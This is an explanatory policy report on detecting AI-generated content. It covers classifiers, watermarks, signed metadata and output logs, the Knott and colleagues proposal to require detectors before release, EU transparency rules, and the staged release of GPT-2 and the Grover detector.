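# Should AI developers build detection tools before they release generative models?

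## How AI-generated content is detected, and what counts as a release

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video on request, and their output now often passes for human work. In *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) argued that no developer should release such a model to the public without a detector, a tool that estimates whether content came from an AI model. Whether this would be a good rule depends partly on what detectors can do and partly on what counts as a release, and people use both "detector" and "release" loosely.

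A teacher reading a student's essay needs to know more than whether it is good. As Knott and colleagues point out, she also needs to know how closely the student engaged with the text and how much the student learned. If a model wrote the essay, it is poor evidence of either. A newspaper editor who receives a striking photograph of a politician, or a voter who sees it online, has different reasons for asking whether a model made it but, like the teacher, did not see how the content was produced.

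*Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024), a guide for the Brookings Institution, compared four ways of identifying AI-generated content. Classifiers need no help from the developer of the generative model, but watermarks, signed metadata and output logs work only if the developer acts before the content leaves its service.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a machine-learning model trained to pick up systematic differences between human and AI-generated work. Because it needs only the content, it can be tried on the output of any model, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Usually anyone can run the check, too. For example, Pangram, which makes detection tools, opened its image classifier to the public in November 2026 through a website and a browser extension, as Sarwar (2026) reported in *Pangram, the gold standard for AI text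 checks, releases Image 1.0 tool*.

Clues that text is AI-generated include habits of phrasing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that AI models use the word "quietly" a lot more than one might expect.

A positive result means that the essay resembles what models write, and a student who happens to write that way gets the same result. Srinivasan found that the tools of the time often misjudged short passages, writing in languages other than English, and even the US Constitution. A negative result means that the classifier found no resemblance, either because a person wrote the essay or because a model wrote it in a style the classifier has not learned to recognise. Srinivasan, like Knott and colleagues, expected classifiers to get worse as generative models improved. They wrote soon after OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, withdrew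 its own text classifier for low accuracy, and their forecast needs checking against current tools.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the content itself. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would work equally well. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and…" could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally the choice is random. With a watermark, it depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check how often the words match those the key would produce. Agreement well above chance is evidence that the model was involved. In images and audio, the pattern is in the pixels or the sound.

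Only the key holder and people the holder authorises can run the check. OpenAI offers a public web page for checking images and audio, but for text it considers applications case by case, from institutions that study watermarking and how people understand its results. A teacher who only wants to grade essays would not qualify. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, open to regulators, media, fact-checkers, educational organisations and some others, according to its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Wider access carries a technical risk, because a person with unlimited use of a detector can keep editing a marked text until it is no longer flagged.

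A positive result means that this developer's model probably handled the text at some stage, but not necessarily that the model wrote it. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, warned communications teams that a press release drafted by a person could carry the mark after Claude had only cleaned up, translated or formatted it. Translation seems to be the most serious case, because Claude chooses every word. A light proofread leaves the watermark only in the corrections, which Anthropic thinks may be too few to register. So a student who wrote an essay in Polish and had Claude translate it into English could hand in a text as heavily marked as one that Claude composed.

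A negative result has many possible causes. Short passages give the detector too little to count, and so do code and strictly factual answers, where the model has few alternatives to choose from. Heavy paraphrasing destroys the watermark. Often the text never had one, because OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, although business customers who build on its models can turn the feature on anywhere.

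### Signed metadata

Signed metadata is a note in a file that records which tool made or processed the file. The note carries a cryptographic signature that exposes later tampering. Most developers follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The developer has to attach the note when it creates the file, and anyone with C2PA software can then read it without a secret key.

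When the note is present, it can be more informative than any other kind of evidence. A sample result in OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* lists the company that signed an image, the model that made it and the time of generation to the second. But camera manufacturers and news organisations use the same standard for ordinary photographs, so the editor has to read what the note records to tell whether AI was involved.

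The teacher can conclude very little from a missing metadata note. A screenshot or a change of file format removes the note, and many platforms strip it on upload. Plain text cannot carry one, so the note helps her only if the student hands in the original file. Two methods can also disagree about one picture. In the same OpenAI sample, the check finds the metadata but not the watermark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) supports using both because metadata carries detail but is easily lost, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

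### Output logs

With an output log, the developer keeps a private record of everything its model generates and compares a submitted text with that record, much as plagiarism software does with published sources. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) worked out a version in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. Their system turns each stored output into a vector yᵢ, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the submitted text, y′, and looks for the closest match:

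score = maxᵢ (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

An exact copy of a logged passage scores 1. The developer picks a threshold, and the tool flags any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more paraphrases but also flags more human writing that happens to resemble a logged passage, and such false alarms become more likely as the log grows. With 15 million stored passages and a 1% false-alarm rate, the tool still caught 97.3% of paraphrased passages in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia.

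The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that only the developer can run such a system, though the developer can let outsiders submit queries. Storage is a minor obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would have needed about five terabytes a month at the time. Privacy is a much larger obstacle because the developer must keep what every user received, and Srinivasan thought the method impractical largely for that reason. The method also fails for open-weight models, whose developers never see what people generate on their own machines.

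A match means that the model once produced something very close to this text, even if a person wrote it first. If a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to fix the commas, the developer's log will hold the corrected essay. The match would be almost perfect, but a watermark check would probably find nothing. No match means that the text is not in this developer's log, or that someone has rewritten it beyond recognition.

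### Reading a result

A missing mark does not show that a person made the content. If Claude's detector finds nothing in a student's essay, the student may have written it, used another company's chatbot or an open-weight model on a laptop, or taken Claude's text and swapped some words. *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, from Monash Lens, describes a student who adds only a few synonyms and passes the watermark test. OpenAI's public tool therefore gives no definite conclusion when it finds no signal. Each company's detector also reads only that company's marks, so a thorough teacher would have to use several and still could not detect text from models that leave no mark.

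A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-made items it wrongly flags as AI-generated, and its detection rate is the share of AI-generated items it correctly flags. Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 70%, roughly what OpenAI reports for its text watermark in Spanish, the best of the EU languages it tested. If a school uses it to check 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by models, the detector catches 70 of those and misses 30. It also flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so about one flag in nine is false.

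Now suppose models wrote only 10 of the 1,000. At the same rates, the detector catches 7 of them and wrongly flags about 10 human essays, so most of the flagged students are innocent. The teacher therefore needs some idea of how common AI use is in her class to judge how likely a flagged essay is to be AI-written. Srinivasan doubted that even a 1% false positive rate would be good enough for education.

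### What counts as a release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways developers can release a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with examples from 2018 to 2022. This report adds the last column below, which follows from who holds the model's files.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer add a watermark later? |
|---|---|---|---|
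| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Google's Imagen | Yes |
| Gradual or staged | More access, or larger versions, step by step | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Depends on the stage |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney | Yes, for new output |
| Cloud or API | Use through the customer's own software | OpenAI's original GPT-3 | Yes, for new output |
| Downloadable | The model's files | Meta's OPT-175B | Not in copies people already have |
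| Fully open | The files, training data and code | BLOOM | Not in copies people already have |

A developer can make a hosted, cloud or downloadable model available to everyone or only to selected people. A limited preview for invited testers is therefore a kind of release, and so is a paid service.

"Before release" has a clear meaning only when a model goes from closed to public in one step, and many do not. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the model's files later. The files leaked 12 days after the hosted launch. A rule that applied at the hosted launch would have required a detector before the leak, but one that applied at the planned publication would have come too late. OpenAI's image model DALL·E 2 went from hosted use to an API after seven months, and it is debatable whether that was a second release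 or only a new way to access the same one.

Both readings of "release" have drawbacks. If the duty begins with the first outside user, it covers small research previews, in which developers may still be finding out how people will use the model. A good deal of unmarked content may already be circulating if the duty begins only at general availability.

Knott and colleagues would apply their rule to models "intended for public use". That phrase covers products and services for the public, and private generators whose output is meant for the public. It excludes a model built for one client if its output stays inside the client company. They did not settle whether the rule should apply to models already in use or to code in public repositories.

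Openness is also a poor guide to how many people can make content with a model. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which is whether people can use it. Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but they estimate that running it locally took at least $200,000 worth of processors. People could use GPT-4 without their own processors to run it, even though OpenAI didn't release its files.

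Detectors come out in stages as well. OpenAI previewed its public tool for checking images in May 2026, added audio in July and extended its marking to text in the EU in October. When Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, it had not yet released the detector. A rule that requires a detector before release has to define when the model and the detector each count as released, and whether a detector that only approved organisations can use is enough.

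### Marking, detecting and labelling

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues drafted to help companies comply with EU law, separates three duties that people often confuse when debating AI-generated content. The provider, the organisation that develops the AI system and puts it on the market, must mark the output with a watermark or signed metadata. It must also offer a detector that people can use to find those marks. The deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system, must label the content, which means openly telling readers or viewers that it is artificial. This would apply, for example, to someone who uses the system to publish a fake but realistic picture of a politician.

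Marking, detecting and labelling AI-generated content are separate duties, and a developer or publisher can meet one without meeting the others. A text watermark is useless to a reader who has no access to the detector. It also isn't a label, because nobody can see it, as Bergmann (2026) stresses in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon*. A classifier can detect AI-generated content that carries no mark, and an honest publisher can label a picture that has no mark and that no detector would catch.

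In 2023, Knott and colleagues called for a reliable detection tool that anyone could use free of charge. They considered labelling rules useful but did not think the public could rely on everyone who spreads AI-generated content to obey them. They did not want the law to prescribe watermarks and left developers to choose the detection method.

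## The case for requiring a working detector before release

In October 2023, Knott and colleagues proposed, as a principle for legislation, that any organisation developing a general-purpose generative model for public use "must demonstrate a reliable detection mechanism" for its output before releasing the model. After release, the organisation would have to let anyone use the detector for free to check whether the model made all or part of a text or picture. The twelve authors included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

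The word "demonstrate" puts the burden on the developer to prove that the detector works. In a later article for the OECD, *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, the group wrote that the EU had written the group's argument into law. The EU's version is weaker. It requires marks that a detector can find, but no shared test or independent audit, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Knott and colleagues did not say who would judge a developer's demonstration.

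### Changes between July and October 2023

Most of the same people had made a narrower proposal three months earlier, in a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative on AI policy. *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) applied the rule only to new models that advanced the state of the art. Knott and colleagues admitted that someone would have to define "state of the art". Such a rule could also miss a cheap, unremarkable model that millions of students use. The October paper covers any general-purpose model for public use. If the law needs a threshold, the paper suggests basing it on how realistic the output is rather than how complex the model is, because developers can train small models to imitate large ones.

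The justification changed too. In July the group relied heavily on a general right to know whether a person or a machine produced something, and wrote that a reader who takes a machine's text for a person's is "being fundamentally misled". In October they still thought one could argue for such a right, but they based their case on the needs of particular readers. This case is easier to defend because someone can accept that a teacher needs to know who wrote an essay without accepting that everyone has a right to know who wrote everything.

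The later version leaves out some of the July report's material. The July report focused on text, suggested limits on how often a person could query the detector, and preferred an international agreement, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model. It also cited OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 in 2019 as a precedent, during which researchers tested detectors before the full model came out. OpenAI never said the release depended on the results.

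### The argument in steps

The October paper makes its case in continuous prose, but the reasoning separates into five claims:

1. Readers need to assess human and AI-generated content differently.
2. As generative models improve, it gets harder to tell the two apart from the content alone.
3. A reliable detector therefore needs a generator that has been adapted to support detection.
4. Only the developer can adapt it.
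5. So the law should make the developer responsible for a working detector.

Readers have several reasons to want to know whether a model wrote a text. An employer reading a contractor's report wants to know how much work the contractor did and how carefully he checked the result. A patient wants to know whether her doctor looked for errors in written advice. A social media moderator wants to know whether a post belongs to a campaign, because one person with a model can write thousands of personalised messages. Knott and colleagues do not claim that human work is better.

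These needs seem real, but knowing that a model wrote something meets them only indirectly. The contractor may have checked an AI-generated report line by line, or written a careless one by hand. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, a follow-up paper by Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), suggests treating a positive result as a reason to ask further questions. A teacher, for example, might talk to the student to find out whether he understands the essay. A detector that makes occasional mistakes is much more acceptable for this purpose than for deciding on a punishment.

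To explain why such needs could justify a law, the October paper compares the rule with food labelling. Consumers have no universal right to know what is in their food, it says, but for certain products and kinds of sale their need is strong enough to justify making the producer pay to inform them. The comparison is good support for charging the producer, but it fits the scope of the rule less well. Food laws can single out particular products, while the detector rule would cover everything a model makes, from medical advice to birthday poems. A defender could reply that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know where a given paragraph will end up.

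Paul Friedl objects to this generality in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026). He argues that the EU rule applies one technical fix to many different problems of deception, each of which needs its own response from several parties. The July report contains a partial answer, which is that schools, platforms and police can each make their own rules about AI-generated content and all find the same detector useful. That seems right, though the detector would not identify which uses are deceptive.

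A generative model learns from human work, so as it gets better at imitating that work, it leaves fewer patterns for a classifier to find in the content alone. Solaiman made the same forecast in early 2023. The 2024 paper adds that publishing a successful classifier can make it fail sooner, because once someone has identified a difference between human and AI-generated content, a developer can train the next model to remove it.

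The forecast that classifiers will get worse is plausible, but it doesn't include a rate. Developers also don't train their models only to imitate people. A chatbot can become more useful while keeping a recognisable style, and a classifier may then go on working. By 2024 the group accepted that outsiders would produce reliable detectors "from time to time" without the developers' help, and gave recent detectors for Stable Diffusion images as an example. This is the claim that depends most on current accuracy figures.

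Knott and colleagues reported an emerging consensus that detection can stay reliable only if developers adapt the generator. Yet they would also accept a method that exploits statistical features of the text, which requires no change to the generator. A developer with a good enough classifier could therefore comply, and the rule could stand even if the pessimistic forecast about classifiers turned out to be wrong. But there would then be less reason to make developers, rather than someone else, supply the detector.

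An adapted generator also helps only with content from developers who cooperate. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) points out that watermarking restrains responsible companies, while a bad actor can train or choose a model that leaves no watermark. It concludes that people will still need detectors that work without watermarks, and Friedl agrees that these may be the only remedy against malicious users. The October paper concedes that state-sponsored groups would ignore the law, and leaves them to ordinary police work. This is a problem for the proposal, since large disinformation campaigns are one of its main justifications. The rule would help a teacher whose students use popular chatbots more than a platform facing a foreign government with its own model.

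Companies other than the developer can also adapt a model for detection. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) distinguishes the developer of a model from the provider who offers it to users. OpenAI is both, while Microsoft is a provider when it builds OpenAI's models into its products. Watermarking needs the provider's cooperation because the mark is added as the model runs. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model could also add a watermark or keep a log.

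Another reason to rely on these companies, according to the group's OECD article, is that only they hold the prompts and can tell how much a person contributed. The 2024 paper suggests that if someone writes a text and asks a chatbot to tidy it up, the company could leave out the watermark or keep the result out of its log. This would protect a student who only wanted her commas fixed. It would also create a loophole, because a student could generate an essay with an unmarked model, paste it into the chatbot as his own draft and ask for a tidy-up. The company would mistake the essay for human writing and leave it unmarked.

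Developers are able to help with detection, but whether the law should oblige them to is a separate question. As Friedl notes, India places detection duties on the services that pass content on, and China divides marking and labelling among AI companies, platforms and users. However, a platform cannot read a secret watermark unless the developer lets it, so even these schemes work better with the developer's cooperation. Developers may not volunteer it. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) analysed 49 policy documents from the US and the EU in *AI Watermarking*. They think that disclosure is unlikely to suit providers' business interests and that policy may have to drive it. Together, these points make a good case for a duty on developers, but not for putting the whole duty on them.

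### Why before release?

Lawmakers could accept all five claims and still give developers a year after release to produce a detector. Neither 2023 text sets out a full argument for requiring one before release, so the argument below is a reconstruction that draws on what Susser and colleagues say about watermarks.

A model's watermark is added as the content is generated, at what Susser and colleagues call its "moment of inception". Marking a finished text means changing its words, for example by swapping synonyms, which can alter the meaning. The developer also cannot recall a text that someone has already pasted into an email. Similarly, a developer can search its logs only for output that it saved. If output is neither watermarked nor logged when the model produces it, neither method can identify it later.

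Suppose a company launches a chatbot in January and adds a watermark in April. If a teacher checks an essay in May that a student wrote with the chatbot in February, she will find no watermark, however good the detector is. If the company hosts the model, new text will carry the watermark from April on, but people who downloaded an open-weight model in January can keep producing unmarked text indefinitely.

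This argument supports requiring a watermark or a log of the model's output at launch, but not a working detector. If a company watermarks output from a January launch and keeps the key, it can publish the detector in April, and a teacher can still use it to identify an essay generated in February. A classifier needs neither a watermark nor a log, since researchers can train one later on samples of the model's output.

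Developers still have a good reason to test the detector before launch. If a company finds out three months after launch that nobody can read its watermark reliably, it has three months of output that it can't reliably identify by watermark. The timing argument therefore supports requiring a demonstration before release, but only readers' immediate need for a public tool can justify requiring one on the first day.

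### How the rule would work

Knott and colleagues set a goal but left the method open so that the law would not go out of date. They welcomed the promise several large companies made at the White House in 2023 to watermark audio and visual content, but criticised it for leaving out text and for committing to a mechanism instead of a result. Fábrega and colleagues warn, however, that without agreed standards, the variety of approaches makes it hard to use the tools together.

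Thousands of products run on a few large models. The rule would apply only to the developers of those models, which keeps the number of regulated organisations small. A company that just writes prompts to turn one of the models into a homework helper, for example, would be exempt, because the original developer's detector should recognise the homework helper's output too. The detector can do this only if the developer's marking stays on in the customer's product.

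A single tool would query the detectors for all the popular models, so that a teacher wouldn't have to try each one in turn. Knott and colleagues thought a company, a non-profit organisation, an international regulator or the developers could run it. They expected a few models to dominate the market, so a tool covering those would catch most AI-generated content.

Combining detectors also combines their mistakes. If ten detectors each have a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the share of human essays that at least one of them flags is

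1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

To keep the combined rate at 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, and detectors with stricter settings usually miss more AI-generated essays. A developer could pass a test of its own detector while the tool that teachers use performs badly. The October paper does not discuss this.

The proposed detector would present results much as plagiarism software does. For a short text, it would give a probability with a margin of uncertainty, or give no result. For a longer one, it could mark the passages that a model probably wrote. A document with a few scattered AI suggestions would count as human, and one full of them as AI-generated.

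People will try to evade any detector, for instance by running a text through paraphrasing software. Knott and colleagues therefore wanted developers to show that their detectors were reliable "in the current adversarial context", that is, against the evasion methods known at the time. They expected an arms race between detectors and evaders with or without a law, and did not promise perfect detection.

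A condition on release is poorly suited to an arms race, because a detector that passes in March may fail in June, after the model is public. The October paper requires the developer to keep the tool available but does not clearly require it to keep the tool reliable. The paper also does not say what should happen if no known method can withstand current attacks. Taken literally, the rule would then block every new model. EU law avoids this by requiring only what is technically feasible, an approach the group approved of in 2024.

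The developer would bear the cost of the detector and could not charge users, though the authors thought advertising might bring in some revenue. Small companies could build on open-source detectors, and governments could fund research. The authors weighed the expense against the burden of having no detector, such as the hours teachers spend checking suspicious essays. They also argued that developers need detectors themselves, since a model trained repeatedly on its own output can deteriorate. The July report expressed hope that companies would compete to build the best detectors, as they already do with models.

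### What the authors left open

Knott and colleagues left acceptable error rates for regulators to set when interpreting the law, so that the rates could change with the technology. Their one fixed principle was that a detector must be tested on human and AI-generated content that was not in its training data. In 2024 they added that the priority should be few false positives, because a false accusation can damage a person's reputation. They also said regulators should check whether false positives are more common for some groups than others.

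An average error rate can hide differences between groups. A false positive rate of 1% across a school could mean 0.5% for 90% of the students and 5.5% for the other 10%, who might be writing in a second language. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) proposes that developers report their watermark detectors' error rates by language and demographic group as a condition of deployment. Developers could easily include these rates in the demonstration that Knott and colleagues want.

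They also left open what to do about models already in use. A condition on release cannot apply to a model that is already out, so a law would have to set a deadline and a penalty for missing it. Even then, watermarks would cover only new output. They expected enforcement to be harder for open-weight models and hoped that licences would help. The term "public use" settled some of the July report's questions about scope, but the October paper does not say whether a university laboratory that puts a model online for anyone to try should meet the same standard as a large company.

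### Duties for media and search companies

A public detector helps only people who think of using it, and most readers will not check every article and photograph they see. In their 2024 paper, Knott and colleagues therefore asked who should do the checking once reliable detectors exist. They expected schools and many businesses to adopt detectors unprompted, to protect their reputations, but were less confident about the companies that distribute content to the public.

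They argued that newspapers and broadcasters have a moral duty to check everything they publish, and that lawmakers should consider making it a legal duty. Under their proposal, editors could still run AI-generated material but would have to label it clearly, even if they had reviewed it, because people who review large amounts of machine output tend to trust it too much. The later OECD article is stricter about realistic fakes of actual people or events, and would ban publishing them except in reports about the fakes themselves.

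Social media companies have less reason to care whether their users' posts are trustworthy, so the group wanted a legal requirement for them. Platforms would scan all posts and label the AI-generated ones, which users could choose not to see. They would remove networks of accounts that one person or group runs to push AI-generated content towards a single goal, and limit the reach of users who publish large amounts of it for advertising money. If the detectors stopped working reliably, platforms would have to tell their users, so that nobody took a missing label as proof that a person made the post.

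Scanning on this scale makes errors far more serious. A platform that checks a million human-made posts with a false positive rate of 1% will wrongly label 10,000 of them as AI-generated. Knott and colleagues replied to worries about free speech by arguing that someone who posts wholly AI-generated content did not express it, and so may have a weaker claim to protection. But people can express a view by sharing words they did not write, and the argument does not apply to someone whose own writing the detector has mislabeled.

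Platforms would also have to report how much AI-generated content they carry and how the amount changes, for example around elections. This may be the easiest duty to defend. Susser and colleagues think watermarks are better suited to measuring the overall share of AI-generated content than to judging single items, much as health officials test wastewater to track disease in a town. An estimate of the share can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable when judging one person's post.

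The 2024 paper proposed similar reports for search engines, and also proposed that search engines hide sites that publish large amounts of AI-generated content without saying so. The OECD article recommends only that regulators monitor what search companies do. It assumes that these companies probably scan for such content already, because they need users to trust their results.

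## The case for staged release and controlled access

Knott and colleagues would require developers to have a working detector before releasing a model. An older approach relies mainly on controlling who gets the model and when, with detection as one aid among several. In a staged release, the developer watches the effects of each step before taking the next. Under structured access, users never receive the model's files.

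The usual example of a staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI also released a detector for it, which was much less accurate than the company thought necessary.

### The GPT-2 release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. It continued whatever text a user gave it, sometimes coherently for a page or more. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fake social media posts and automate spam. So it released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

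OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program warns its maker before telling the public. In its February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, it revised its position and said it would publish larger and larger versions, MIT Technology Review reported.

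| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a first analysis of how detectable they were, and private access to the larger models for partners |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Early results from partners and a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
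| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector |

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, which accompanied the August stage, names four research partners. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools readers. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism looked at uses by extremists, and the University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether detectors still worked after someone had fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on specialised text).

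In one group of readers surveyed by Cornell, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Cornell also had people score text from three sizes of GPT-2 out of 10 for credibility. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote in its November post, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, that the small increase from the 774-million version to the full one made it more inclined to publish the full model.

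This is how staged release should work, with evidence from one step informing the next. But Cornell could score the full model because OpenAI had shared it privately, so OpenAI could have learned the same thing without publishing any of the smaller versions.

The Middlebury results were less reassuring. Researchers there fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced propaganda for all four ideologies. Detectors had low accuracy on this text, but they could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that it was machine-generated.

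### The GPT-2 detector

In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on many kinds of generated text. The methods it knew of were accurate in the low to mid-90s, and fine-tuning the generator lowered their accuracy. Among a million human-written posts, a detector that is 95% accurate could raise 50,000 false alarms, while one that is 99.99% accurate could raise 100.

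The detector that OpenAI published in November caught about 95% of the full model's output. The announcement gives no separate false positive rate. OpenAI built the detector by training RoBERTa, an existing text-analysis model, to distinguish GPT-2's writing from the web pages GPT-2 had learned from. Larger models' output was harder to classify, but training on that output made the detector more accurate and robust.

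OpenAI judged the detector too weak to use alone and recommended combining it with metadata, human judgement and public education. It published the full GPT-2 model anyway, partly to help others study detection. OpenAI had said that its partners' findings would influence the decision, and the Texas group was studying detectability, but it never set a minimum accuracy for a detector. If OpenAI had made its own August estimate a condition of release, the full model would have stayed private. A watermark would not have solved the problem, because anyone running the downloaded model could have left it out.

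### What the episode established

By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". The delay may have helped, but GPT-2 may also have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. OpenAI also admitted that it could not know of every threat. Nobody can know what would have happened if it had published everything in February.

The barrier to replicating GPT-2 was also fairly low. A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) estimated that reproducing the model in a month would take 80 graphics processors and about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, then published their own full-size version before OpenAI released the original. Connor Leahy also trained a model of that size but decided not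 to release it. According to his *Addendum*, it performed significantly worse than GPT-2.

OpenAI had expected others to replicate GPT-2. In February it said it wanted to limit how many organisations could publish such a model at first, and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. It had some success, as the software company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also held back their larger models, and by August nobody had published one of GPT-2's full size. By November others had released larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case. The last few months of delay therefore helped set a precedent more than they improved safety.

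Some critics thought the exercise was publicity. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, which led to a burst of stories on the same day about an AI too dangerous to release. The Next Web thought the only news was that a larger model wrote better text. Others suspected a commercial motive, since OpenAI launched a for-profit division a month later. OpenAI said it needed the division to pay for computing and staff (Synced, 2019). That does not address the suspicion about GPT-2, but OpenAI's free release of the full model nine months later is evidence against it.

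A more substantial criticism was that secrecy stopped artists and hobbyists from showing the public what the model could do, while states and organisations with enough resources could still build their own. Dynamically Typed's *Should OpenAI open-source their impressive new language model?* made this argument, agreeing with Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher who had called for full publication. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied by questioning the assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself.

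In May, OpenAI published sample outputs for researchers, with about 250,000 texts for each model and generation setting. Anyone could train a detector on these without having the full model. Researchers who wanted to modify the model had to become partners, and OpenAI chose the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board", so that testers would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

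### Grover and the case for releasing generators

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) argued that keeping generators private would make the public less safe. They built Grover, a model that writes a complete news article, including an author and a headline, in the style of a chosen website. When Grover rewrote human propaganda, readers' average trust rose from 2.19 to 2.42 on a three-point scale.

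They then turned Grover into a detector by training a copy of it to label articles as human or machine-written. All the detectors in the comparison had 5,000 machine-written articles to learn from, and guessing would have scored 50%. The abstract contrasts 92% accuracy for Grover with 73% for the best alternative. The detailed results, which use the generation settings that each detector found hardest, show how much of this gap comes from size:

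| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy against the largest Grover |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7% |
| BERT | 110 million | 67.2% |

The largest Grover beat the best alternative by 21.5 percentage points, but it was more than four times as big. When both models had 355 million parameters, Grover beat GPT-2 by 9.4 points. So a detector benefits from being related to the generator, but more than half of the 21.5-point advantage came from using a larger model.

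Zellers and colleagues explained the family advantage by the way a generator picks tokens. At each step it might consider only the likeliest ones, which together make up 96% of the probability, and ignore the rest. People sometimes choose a token from the ignored 4%. If each token in a human text has a 96% chance of falling inside the generator's range, the chance that 100 tokens in a row all do so is

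0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7%

A long text with no unlikely tokens is suspicious. But which tokens count as unlikely depends on the generator, and another copy of Grover can estimate that better than BERT can.

Zellers and colleagues concluded that releasing strong generators is critical, because otherwise people would have little recourse against attackers who build their own. Their evidence shows that having a generator like the attacker's helps whoever builds a detector, but it doesn't convince me that release is critical, because a developer can build the detector itself and offer it as a service.

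A detector also doesn't have to be built from a related generator. A Grover detector identified GPT-2's news articles with 96% accuracy, and OpenAI's detector, which used BERT's close relative RoBERTa, reached about 95% on GPT-2 text. The tests differed too much to rank these results, but both detectors worked well on a generator from a different family or organisation.

Another of their experiments supports staging. A detector trained on only a few articles from the largest Grover model was about 50% accurate. Adding articles from the mid-sized version raised its accuracy to about 78%. Publishing a smaller model first therefore gives defenders training data that helps them detect the larger model's output.

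### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

The case for releasing Grover borrows an idea from computer security, that defenders gain from seeing an attack early. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when this holds. According to the paper, it depends on whether attackers could have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they are able to use it, whether a good defence exists, and how hard that defence is to spread.

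Publishing a software flaw is usually better than keeping it secret, because a programmer can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is often similarly hard to fix, because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop people trusting familiar voices.

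Publishing a model most helps attackers who can run it but could not have built it. A government could probably have reproduced GPT-2, but many spammers could not, so withholding a model can still help even when some attackers could build their own. Defenders often include companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and are likely to find the same knowledge without help. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will publish soon. They argue that each researcher should ask what policy the whole field should follow.

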